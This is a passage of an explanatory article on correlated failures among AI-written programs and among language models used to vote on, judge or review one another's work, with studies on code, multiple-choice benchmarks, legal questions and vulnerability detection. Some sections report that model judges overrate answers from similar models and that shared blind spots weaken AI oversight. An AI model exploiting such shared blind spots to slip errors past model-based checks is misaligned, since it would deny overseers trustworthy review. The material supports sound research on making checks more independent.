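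On this pattern, when one of two randomly chosen agent versions failed, the other also failed about 15% of the time, compared with a little under 2% for the students' versions.

The cause was a mistake in geometry. Three of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three radar echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius, and most of the faulty versions mishandled the two that use non-consecutive echoes. Many of them calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

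The points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 centered on (5,0) contains all three, but their circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three, has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

Random inputs seldom expose the mistake. A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing the acceptance test of 200 random inputs. ORA had found the same mistake in programs that people wrote for this specification more than thirty years ago. The models may have learned it from human code, or they may have made it for the same reason people do, because the circumcircle has a well-known formula. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

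Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That doesn't explain the fault in checking whether three points fit inside a circle, because that question has only one right answer. It explains a fault in two other conditions much better. These hold if the angle made by three points is less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, where ε is an input. The specification doesn't say whether to measure the angle between 0 and π or all the way round, up to 2π. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change the result here because the comparison function keeps only six significant digits.

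Suppose the limit π − ε is 0.5 and the angle is 0.499997. These numbers differ when rounded to six significant digits, so a program that measures the smaller angle finds that it is below the limit. A program that measures the larger angle, going the other way round, compares 5.783188 with 5.783185. Both round to 5.78319, so it finds no difference. The reference program used the smaller angle, and some versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the larger one. Those versions failed only because the reference program had made the other choice, the kind of failure ORA had objected to in the original experiment.

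The remaining faults were more ordinary. They included a wrong formula for a radius, a distance measured to a line segment where the specification asks for an infinite line, and missing checks on whether a condition applies.

None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI Codex ever failed, whereas each of the other four agent products had at least one failing version. All the Codex programs came from one company's models, so their success may also be a result of lineage.

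### What a vote of three gained

Ron and colleagues regard their results as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They formed all 17,296 groups of three from the 48 versions and took a majority vote in each. A single version failed 387.44 times on average, while a group failed 130.99 times on average, and 11,844 groups never failed.

Most of those groups, 10,296 of them, contained at least two of the 27 perfect versions, so a majority vote couldn't fail. Only 1,548 groups avoided failure because their members failed on different inputs. Voting therefore removed every failure in 22% of the 7,000 groups with at most one perfect version, where success wasn't already guaranteed.

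Much of the fall in the average also comes from the worst version. Voting masked most of its 10,469 failures because no other version shared them. Without that version, the pattern above gives an average of about 173 failures for one version and 123 for a vote, so the gain drops from a factor of 3 to 1.4. No group failed more than 419 times, and almost every group that failed did so on the same 419 inputs.

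On those inputs, voting and comparing give very different results.

| Event on the 419 shared inputs | Share of possible choices |
|---|---|
| One version is wrong | 37.5% |
| A majority of three is wrong | 31% |
| Two versions are both wrong | 14% |
| Three versions are all wrong | 5% |

Voting barely helps, because a group of three versions can easily include two of the 18 faulty ones. A tester who compares three versions would see a difference unless all three were faulty or all three were right. However, when the outputs differed, the majority would be wrong 37% of the time.

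Every result is either true or false, so two versions that both mistakenly use the circumcircle almost certainly give the same wrong output. A tester comparing only those two could run all million inputs and see no sign of the mistake.

### A study of 224 contest problems

The launch interceptor is only one specification. In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues reported a much broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust). They used three prompting styles: a plain request for the program, a request to reason step by step first, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and style.

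The researchers chose problems of medium difficulty from a collection of 1,651, judging difficulty from programs that other models had written. They removed 824 problems as too hard and 342 as too easy, because a problem that every program solves, or none does, reveals little about shared failures. The results therefore apply to problems on which models often make mistakes, not to programming in general.

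Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what the problem allows, such as the largest permitted size. A program had to pass three basic tests to enter the study, and about 41% did not.

Nogueira and colleagues then counted how many tests each pair of programs failed together. Suppose that program *i* fails *F*ᵢ of *T* tests and program *j* fails *F*ⱼ. If each program's failures were scattered at random over the tests, the average number of shared failures would be:

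E = *F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ / *T*

Their score is the difference between the observed number of shared failures, O, and this expected number, measured in standard deviations:

Z = (O − E) / √Var, where Var = *F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ(*T* − *F*ᵢ)(*T* − *F*ⱼ) / (*T*²(*T* − 1))

If two programs each fail three of ten tests and their failures are independent, they should share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A pair that shares two failures is about 1.6 standard deviations above that average, and a pair that shares all three is 3 standard deviations above it.

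The average score was 2.04 on the ordinary tests, and about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On the edge cases, the average rose to 3.39 and the share of significant pairs to about 72%. Part of the rise in the average comes from the larger number of tests, because two programs that fail exactly the same tests score √(*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of tests. This maximum is 3 for the ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the average number of edge cases. The two averages are roughly 68% and 77% of these maximums, so failures align more closely on edge cases, but the raw scores exaggerate the difference.

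The calculation also treats all tests as equally hard, though they aren't. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that uneven difficulty makes even independently written programs fail together. A score of 2.04 is therefore good evidence that the failures aren't independent, but it doesn't show that the models' common origins caused this. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and separated the edge cases partly to reduce its effect. The study included no faulty human programs for the same problems, which would have shown whether models share more failures than people do.

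Pairs of programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher on average than pairs from different models, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Prompting style had almost no effect on the overlap, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

### How much of the possible gain remained

Nogueira and colleagues also simulated majority votes. They defined reliability as the chance of passing every test for a problem. It was 0.88 on average for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. The 0.88 is puzzling because only about 68% of the programs in the study passed all their tests, though that figure of 0.88 may leave out the edge cases.

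An improvement of only 0.03 could mean that the programs had little room to improve or that they failed together. To distinguish these explanations, Nogueira and colleagues divided the actual gain by the gain expected if failures were independent. For five versions the ratio was 0.44, which implies that reliability would have risen to about 0.95 if failures had been independent.

| Versions in the group | Share of the possible gain, three versions | Share of the possible gain, five versions |
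|---|---|---|
| Any mixture | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |

A vote among five programs from one model captured less than a quarter of the possible gain. Mixing models nearly doubled that share, and some mixtures did much better than others. GPT-OSS, an openly released OpenAI model, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest overlap score, 0.80. Groups of five programs drawn from these two models captured 69% of the possible gain.

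No mixture of models was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Developers who want the most reliable program should therefore first find out which model is best. In differential testing, a weaker model can still expose a stronger model's mistake, even if adding it to a vote makes the result worse.

Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand to find out why programs failed together. In one problem, which concerns how values connect across a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs made the same underlying mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the positions of the values. Nogueira and colleagues call this an illusion of diversity. The diversity is still useful to a tester, because comparing two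 programs that fail different tests reveals a difference on those tests even if their mistakes have the same cause.

On another problem, 254 programs repeated a step many times instead of calculating the result directly, and ran out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them. Every tester would notice these joint failures, because the programs don't finish. The study recorded which tests the programs failed but not whether their wrong outputs matched, so its figures overstate how many failures a comparison of outputs would miss.

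Nogueira and colleagues tested mostly small or old models, including Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 3, and left out the largest commercial systems, partly because of cost. The stronger models in their study had less in common with the others, so the problem might shrink as models improve. But Ron and colleagues used newer models, and 18 of their 48 programs still failed on the same inputs.

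### Disagreement as a measure of error

A tester can also get several versions by asking one model for the same program repeatedly. A model generates text partly at random, so the programs usually differ. Valentin and colleagues estimate how often the model is wrong from differences between the programs' outputs, without a reference program.

Fix one task, and let X be a random input. The *error* E is the probability that a program drawn from the model gives the wrong output on X. The *incoherence* I is the probability that two programs, drawn separately, give different outputs on X. If each input has one right output, at least one of two programs that disagree must be wrong. The probability that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so:

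I ≤ 2E

When two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, so programs that disagree on 10% of inputs must be wrong on at least 5% on average. The disagreement rate puts no upper limit on the error. A model that writes the same wrong program every time has a disagreement rate of zero and can have an error of 100%.

The gap between I and 2E depends on joint failures. Let J be the probability that both programs are wrong, and S the probability that both are wrong with the same output. Exactly one program is wrong with probability 2(E − J), and both are wrong in different ways with probability J − S. Adding these gives:

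I = 2E − J − S

The table applies this to a model that is wrong on 10% of inputs.

| How the programs fail | J | S | Incoherence | Lower limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, with wrong outputs that never match | 1% | 0% | 19% | 9.5% |
| Half the time together, with the same output | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Always together, with the same output | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Joint failures lower the error estimate that incoherence gives. Identical wrong outputs lower it twice, because they count both as joint failures and as matching outputs. Incoherence therefore underestimates the error most on tasks that the model consistently misunderstands.

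Valentin and colleagues prove that a tester who makes 299 random comparisons, each with a new input and two new programs, and sees no difference can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate I is at most 1%. The error rate E may still be large, however many comparisons the tester runs.

One study tested sixteen models on two sets of short Python tasks, 164 in HumanEval and 426 in MBPP. For each task, the researchers drew ten programs from each model and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. Among the tasks on which a model made errors, its programs disagreed on an average of 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. On the remaining third or so, the programs never disagreed, so comparing their outputs would not have warned a tester of the errors.

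Agreement lowered the expected error. On MBPP, the average error was 30% over all tasks and 19% over the tasks in which all ten programs agreed. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 11% and 5%. But a 19% chance of a wrong output is still high for programs that agreed on every comparison.

Generating more programs exposed more errors, but with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs exposed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, from 0.2 to 1 increased the share from 54% to 81%. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 increased it only from 68% to 74%, as one would expect if many of the remaining faults were the same in every program.

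Results differ widely between the models in this average. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), gives the HumanEval results for each model.

| Model | Average error | Tasks with errors that disagreement exposed | Average error when all ten programs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | 11.4% | 85% | 4.2% |
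| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 70% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 72% | 4.2% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 28% | 5.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B was the least accurate of the sixteen models, but its mistakes varied, so agreement among its programs was good evidence that they were right. The two Claude models were the most accurate, but their programs rarely differed. When ten programs from Claude 4 Opus agreed, the expected error was 6.0%, only slightly below the 6.3% expected without running any of them.

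Some of these errors may be due to the tasks rather than the programs. If a task description is ambiguous or its reference program is wrong, the experiment can count a model's consistent and sensible answer as an error. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist. These cases probably make up a larger share of the errors of accurate models, which would make the Claude results look worse than they are.

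Incoherence worked better for ranking models than for judging single programs. Ranking the sixteen models by the share of tasks with no disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the share with no errors, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). This is useful for choosing a model, but less useful for deciding whether to trust ten matching programs.

### Samples that agree on a wrong answer

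Some methods for choosing among generated programs assume that wrong programs tend to give different outputs from one another. *CoSPlay* (2026) has a model write random inputs, runs the candidate programs on them and groups the programs that give the same outputs. It favors the largest group, on the argument that correct programs always match while a wrong program becomes exponentially less likely to match another as the number of inputs grows.

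That argument holds for random slips but fails for a shared misconception, however many inputs the tester adds. Even a million inputs didn't separate the failures of the sixteen launch interceptor programs. The largest group would still have been right in that experiment, because 30 of the 48 versions were correct on the difficult inputs. But it would be wrong on any task that more than half of the programs misread in the same way.

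*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that when a task description leaves something open, language models frequently produce programs that all follow the same incorrect interpretation. The study concludes that disagreement between programs is a meaningful warning, but that agreement is not evidence that either the description or the program is right.

Adding a second model breaks up some groups of wrong programs that behave alike. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) looked at problems for which at least three of the sampled programs were wrong. Wrong programs from a single model often behaved alike. When three programs came from GLM4-9B and three from Qwen3-8B, two small models from different companies, nearly all six behaved alike on only 6% of these problems.

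Comparing programs from different models still misses some errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had four models write programs for the 164 HumanEval tasks, ran them on about 25 inputs per task, and chose one program for each task by agreement. All four programs behaved alike on 147 tasks, and the chosen program passed a separate set of tests on 95.2% of those, compared with 52.9% of the 17 tasks where the programs differed. The chosen program failed on 15 tasks in total. All four programs had behaved alike on seven of these, so disagreement flagged only about half of the errors. Choosing by agreement solved 90.9% of tasks, slightly fewer than the 93.3% solved by the best single model.

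A tester can check a program against a *postcondition* instead of another program. A postcondition is a statement that any correct output must satisfy, and a model can write one from the task description without seeing the program. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives an example in which this failed. The model generated the postcondition separately, but it followed the same faulty algorithm as the program and therefore accepted the program's wrong output.

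## Language models used to check one another

A language model can also check work without writing a program. A developer can put one question to several models and take the most common answer, have one model review code that another wrote, or ask a second model whether a suspected vulnerability is real. The question then serves as the specification, and each model's answer as a version. If two models give the same answer, the comparison shows no discrepancy, just as when two parsers both return "cat".

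Many of these answers are one of four options, or a plain yes or no, so wrong ones often match.

### What an agreed answer is worth

Suppose two models answer four-option questions, and each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. If a wrong model chooses at random among the three wrong options, the two give the same wrong answer on a third of that 1%, or 0.33% of all questions. The models therefore agree on 81.33% of questions, and about 0.4% of the agreed answers (0.33/81.33) are wrong.

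Suppose two models each err on 10% of questions, the second errs on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, and they choose the same option 87% of the time when both are wrong. Both are then wrong on 6% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 5.22%. Both are right on 86%. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is 5.22/91.22, or about 5.7%, which is fourteen times what it would be if their errors were independent.

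The 60% is an assumption, and the 87% comes from a study of legal questions described below. The table varies both.

| Second model wrong when the first is | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Agreed answers that are wrong | First model's errors that a comparison exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 33% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 60% | 33% | 2.3% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 4.0% | 64% |
| 60% | 87% | 5.7% | 48% |
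| 60% | 100% | 6.5% | 40% |

The bottom row also describes a yes-or-no question. Agreement still cuts the chance of error from 10% to 6.5%, but a developer who assumed independence would expect it to fall to 1.2%.

As with generated programs, disagreement understates correlated errors. Every model in the example is equally accurate, but the independent pair disagrees on 19% of questions, while the pair with 60% and 87% disagrees on only 9%.

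### Where common errors come from

Models have several reasons to make the same mistakes:

- **Training data.** A false claim that many web pages repeat can reach every model trained on them.
- **Base models.** Developers often start from an existing model and train it further, and the new model keeps most of what the old one learned, mistakes included.
- **Distillation.** A developer can train a model on another model's outputs. The student copies some of the teacher's errors, even if the two come from different companies.
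- **Tuning.** After the main training, companies teach their models to follow instructions and reward the answers that people prefer. Similar methods can push different models toward the same answers.

Language models can also fail together because of the questions. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that even unrelated answerers fail together if some questions are harder than others. If a question's answer key is wrong, every well-informed language model will appear to fail.

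Researchers can seldom separate these causes, because most companies don't publish their training data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that proving similarity causes harm would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The evidence therefore mostly shows which models make the same errors, and how often.

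### Matching mistakes in 350 models

The largest measurement is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

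For each pair of models on the leaderboards, the study counted how often their answers matched on questions that both got wrong. This is the quantity *c* in the earlier formula for silent failures, averaged over the questions.

| Leaderboard | Average match when both are wrong | Match expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

The expected rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on that leaderboard matched more often than they would by random choice, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

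Some pairs had an obvious common origin, such as two of Meta's Llama models, one of which extended the other's line to handle images. When both of those models were wrong, their answers matched 97% of the time. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. A developer who chose those two because they came from different companies would in effect have had only one checker.

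A regression on the Hugging Face data associated a shared company with a match rate 6.6 percentage points higher and a shared base architecture with a rate 7.6 points higher. More accurate models also matched more often, even after controlling for company and architecture. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of 5.5 points, compared with 2.2 points for a shared company. This is the study's most awkward result for developers, because they most want to use the best models as checkers.

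Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, though, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting. Human candidates who err would probably also match more than a third of the time on Helm. The comparison shows that matching mistakes are common, but not that models match more than people would. It also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which the example above shows is just as important.

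Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when a model marks other models' answers using its own as the answer key. In the example with 60% and 87%, the first model would mark 91.2% of the second's answers as right, when 90% are. The two figures are close because the first model's marking mistakes largely cancel out. It accepts wrong answers on 5.2% of questions and rejects right ones on 4%. In the study, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company or with the same architecture, and underrated models more accurate than themselves.

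### Separating similarity from accuracy

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a raw rate of agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. κ is 0 when models agree only at the chance rate, and its maximum is 1. In the example, chance agreement is 81.33% and the correlated pair agrees on 91.22%, so κ is about 0.53. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model that barely prefers A counts as close to one that barely prefers B.

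Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, so that distillation or further training within a company would not distort the result. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and models with an unusual architecture, such as Mamba, did not clearly depart from it.

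Goel and colleagues also tested whether a judge favors models that resemble it. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models, using only their own knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, marked with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all judges, marks rose with the similarity between judge and model even after allowing for the models' real accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Choosing a judge from a different company than the model it marks is therefore not enough to make it neutral.

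CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, whereas a developer who adds a checker mainly cares what happens when something goes wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore define *correlated wrong-answer agreement* as the share of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one is wrong:

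CWA = P(both wrong with the same answer) / P(at least one wrong)

In the example, the correlated pair scores 5.22/14, or 37%. The independent pair scores 0.33/19, or 1.8%.

Some options tempt every model, so Tieman and Markou estimate from the other models how often two wrong answers to each question match. Call the average *h*. If two models are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors are independent apart from this common temptation, the expected score is:

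CWA expected = *h* × *p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂)

With *h* = 0.87 and both probabilities at 10%, this is 4.6%, so temptation explains little of the 37% in the example. Most of the 37% comes from the models being wrong on the same questions.

Tieman and Markou then tried to predict the excess from how the models write. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they compressed the responses separately and together. If the joint file is much smaller than the separate files combined, the texts share patterns. Texts that use similar letters and symbols also compress well together, so the researchers repeated the test on scrambled copies and kept only the difference that didn't also appear in those copies. They treat the result as an estimate of how differently the two models generate text.

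Across ten benchmarks, pairs that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answers less often. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on every benchmark, but the interval excluded zero on only four. Excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance predicts.

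The correlation is modest, but the texts used for the prediction were unrelated to the benchmark questions. Tieman and Markou studied only existing pairs and did not test whether groups chosen for their differences would catch more errors.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá tested majority voting in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). They put 305 four-option questions to fifteen models without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of them correctly, while a majority vote of all fifteen was correct on 84.3%.

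The vote lost partly because it weighted weak and strong models equally. The fifteen models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the weakest scored 57.7%. The vote still beat the average by nearly ten percentage points and outscored eleven of the models, so it would have helped a developer who didn't know which model was best.

The vote did no better because the models' errors were correlated. If fifteen models with these accuracies failed independently, at least eight would be right on about 98% of questions. The actual vote was wrong on 15.7% of questions, roughly eight times the remaining 2%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

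At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the group had the knowledge to answer them but the vote failed to extract it. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because fifteen people guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. A right answer within a large group is of little use without some way to recognize it.

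A tester would find it more useful to count the questions that every model got wrong, because no model's correct answer could expose the error. All fifteen models were wrong on five questions and right on 95. Comparing their answers would still have shown a difference on those five if the models had chosen different wrong options, although the 87% figure makes that unlikely for any given pair. Some of the hardest questions were unfair because they depended on a document that the models didn't have or on a ruling made after their training, and one had an error in its options.

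The models' answers grouped more by ability than by company. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the same developer. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models are more alike, but agreement here includes right answers, and two models that are usually right must usually agree.

### When one model repeats itself

Asking one model several times is cheaper than asking several models, but its answers may agree because it makes the same mistake each time, as with Valentin and colleagues' generated programs.

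*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computing course, who had asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult four-option science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The 265,000 answers covered only 394 different questions.

More consistent answers were more often right, but the link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. It was weakest for the largest model, GPT-4.1. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. Ding suggests that tuning may teach a model to favor a single answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

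Part of the consistency also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and both models tested chose option D less often than they should have, whatever it contained. Two models with the same bias could agree for that reason alone.

Ding then checked whether models from another company, Anthropic, made the same mistakes as GPT-4.1. The samples were very small, with 46 questions in all and between 12 and 15 that both models in a pair got wrong.

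| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | about 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | about 3 |

The chance figures account for each model's tendency to favor certain answer letters. The excess over chance was statistically significant for the first two models but not for Opus. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions, though Ding warns that a few GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys. On questions this hard, models from different companies could agree and still be wrong. GPT-4.1 and each Claude model agreed on 48% to 63% of the questions, so at least a fifth, and possibly nearly half, of their agreed answers were wrong.

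### Confirming a vulnerability, or its absence

In security review, reviewers may use a second model to check whether a suspected vulnerability is real, or whether code with no reported problem is safe. Both questions have yes-or-no answers, so when both models are wrong they agree, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The shared error is a false alarm in the first case and a missed vulnerability in the second.

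Suppose two models each miss 30% of vulnerable functions and raise false alarms on 20% of safe ones. A team can report a function if either model flags it, or only if both do. In the columns for shared errors, the second model repeats 60% of the first's misses and 60% of its false alarms.

| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Missed, shared errors | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, shared errors |
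|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Report if either flags it | 9% | 18% | 36% | 28% |
| Report only if both flag it | 51% | 42% | 4% | 12% |

Requiring one model to confirm the other's warnings reduces false alarms but increases misses, while accepting code as safe only when neither model objects does the opposite. Shared errors weaken the benefit of either rule. Shared false alarms triple the number that remain under the first rule, and shared misses double the number of vulnerabilities missed under the second.

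Voting among models can reduce false alarms but miss more vulnerabilities. Zibaeirad (2025), in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, had ten open models examine vulnerable Linux kernel code and the corrected versions, and counted code as vulnerable only if 70% of the models flagged it. The vote recognized 179 vulnerable samples, but seven of the ten models each recognized more on their own. It also recognized 136 corrected samples, more than each of seven models did. The small model Llama 3 8B recognized 286 vulnerable samples but only 17 corrected ones, because it flagged almost everything. Only two models noticed a flaw in how the kernel read the size of a file, so the vote discarded both correct warnings.

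In *MultiVer* (2026), several model-based agents looked for vulnerabilities. Weighted voting among the agents found only 37.7% of them, fewer than any of the systems it was compared with.

How often models share false alarms depends on the task. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes several harmless pieces of C code that every leading commercial model in its test flagged as vulnerable, so asking one of those models to confirm another's report would not have exposed the error. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched security logs for signs of an intrusion. Most false alarms came from only one or two of them, so checking with a second model would have removed many.

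Sometimes a team asks the model that raised a report to reconsider it in a new session. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, did this with 24 combinations of model and software that searched a real program for unpublished vulnerabilities. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 of their own reports, but later review judged 680 of those reports correct. Fewer flaws than correct reports were lost, because a model often rejected one report of a flaw and kept another. When each flaw is counted once per model and run, the recheck kept 3,979 confirmed findings and lost 455, or about one in ten.

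### When a second reviewer helps

Reviewers looking for mistakes don't have to agree, and the second adds its findings to those of the first. A different model can therefore help even if the two share many blind spots. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted 150 errors in them.

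Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing in a new session, found 56 of the 150 errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), so one review by each model found a third more errors than two by Claude.

Both reviewers in the mixed pair missed the same 65 errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 54 (94 × 86 / 150). Using another company's model reduced the shared misses but did not make the two reviewers' misses independent.

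Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, rather than from the two models being different. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Song also used a program to match findings to errors, partly by looking for Korean keywords. It may have credited Claude with too few errors, because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that run were in English. The study has a single author, and some of its records of Claude's reviews can't be checked.

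A different model didn't help if it was weak. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a new session. Claude scored highest on code, but on the tutorials all six arrangements with another company's model beat every Claude arrangement. Other companies' models also made their own mistakes, such as reporting that features of Claude's software did not exist, which Song attributes to gaps in their training data.

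Letting the reviewer rewrite the code is riskier. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each wrote programs, which one of the models then reviewed and revised.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
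| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it fixed most of what Claude fixed in them, so only a small part of the improvement came from using a different model. Claude wrote better programs, and GPT-5.5's revisions made them worse. If GPT-5.5 had only listed its objections, the working programs would have stayed intact until someone had examined those objections.

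Different models also find different flaws in a larger search. Galea Curmi and Wilde's 24 combinations, run twice each, found 265 confirmed security flaws. The most successful combination, which used Z.AI's GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60.4%), and 38 were each found by only one model. Running the same model twice also helped, since a single run found on average only 68% to 91% of the flaws that model found in two runs.

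Models seem less able to make up for one another's failures when they repair vulnerabilities. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), fourteen models tried to fix 56 vulnerabilities, and only two of the vulnerabilities they fixed were fixed by a single model.

### The misses that nobody counted

Most research on combining models for vulnerability detection reports how many errors the combination makes. Some studies also show that models get different samples right. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) argues for combining five models because the samples they get right only partly overlap. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) found that models given the raw source code caught some vulnerable functions that models given a diagram of its structure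 missed. Both results show that a second model can be right where the first is wrong, but they don't show how many flaws remain when both models find nothing.

None of the vulnerability studies described here reports how often two particular models miss the same real flaw. False alarms are easier to compare, because in each one the model flags a suspicious function or event. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* points out that a miss usually leaves no output to examine, since the model treats the activity as harmless. Song could count shared misses only because someone had planted the errors and kept a list.

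Galea Curmi and Wilde give a lower limit for a real program. Their final list has 841 confirmed findings, including ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. Of these, 65 (nearly 8%) were found by none of the 48 runs in the main comparison. The project found those 65 in other ways, and the count excludes any flaw it never found.

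## Choosing and measuring more independent checks

A team can reduce shared misses by choosing checks that work differently, and it can estimate how many remain. It can't eliminate them, because every check has something in common with the program it tests, usually the specification or the person who read it.

### Telling teams to work differently

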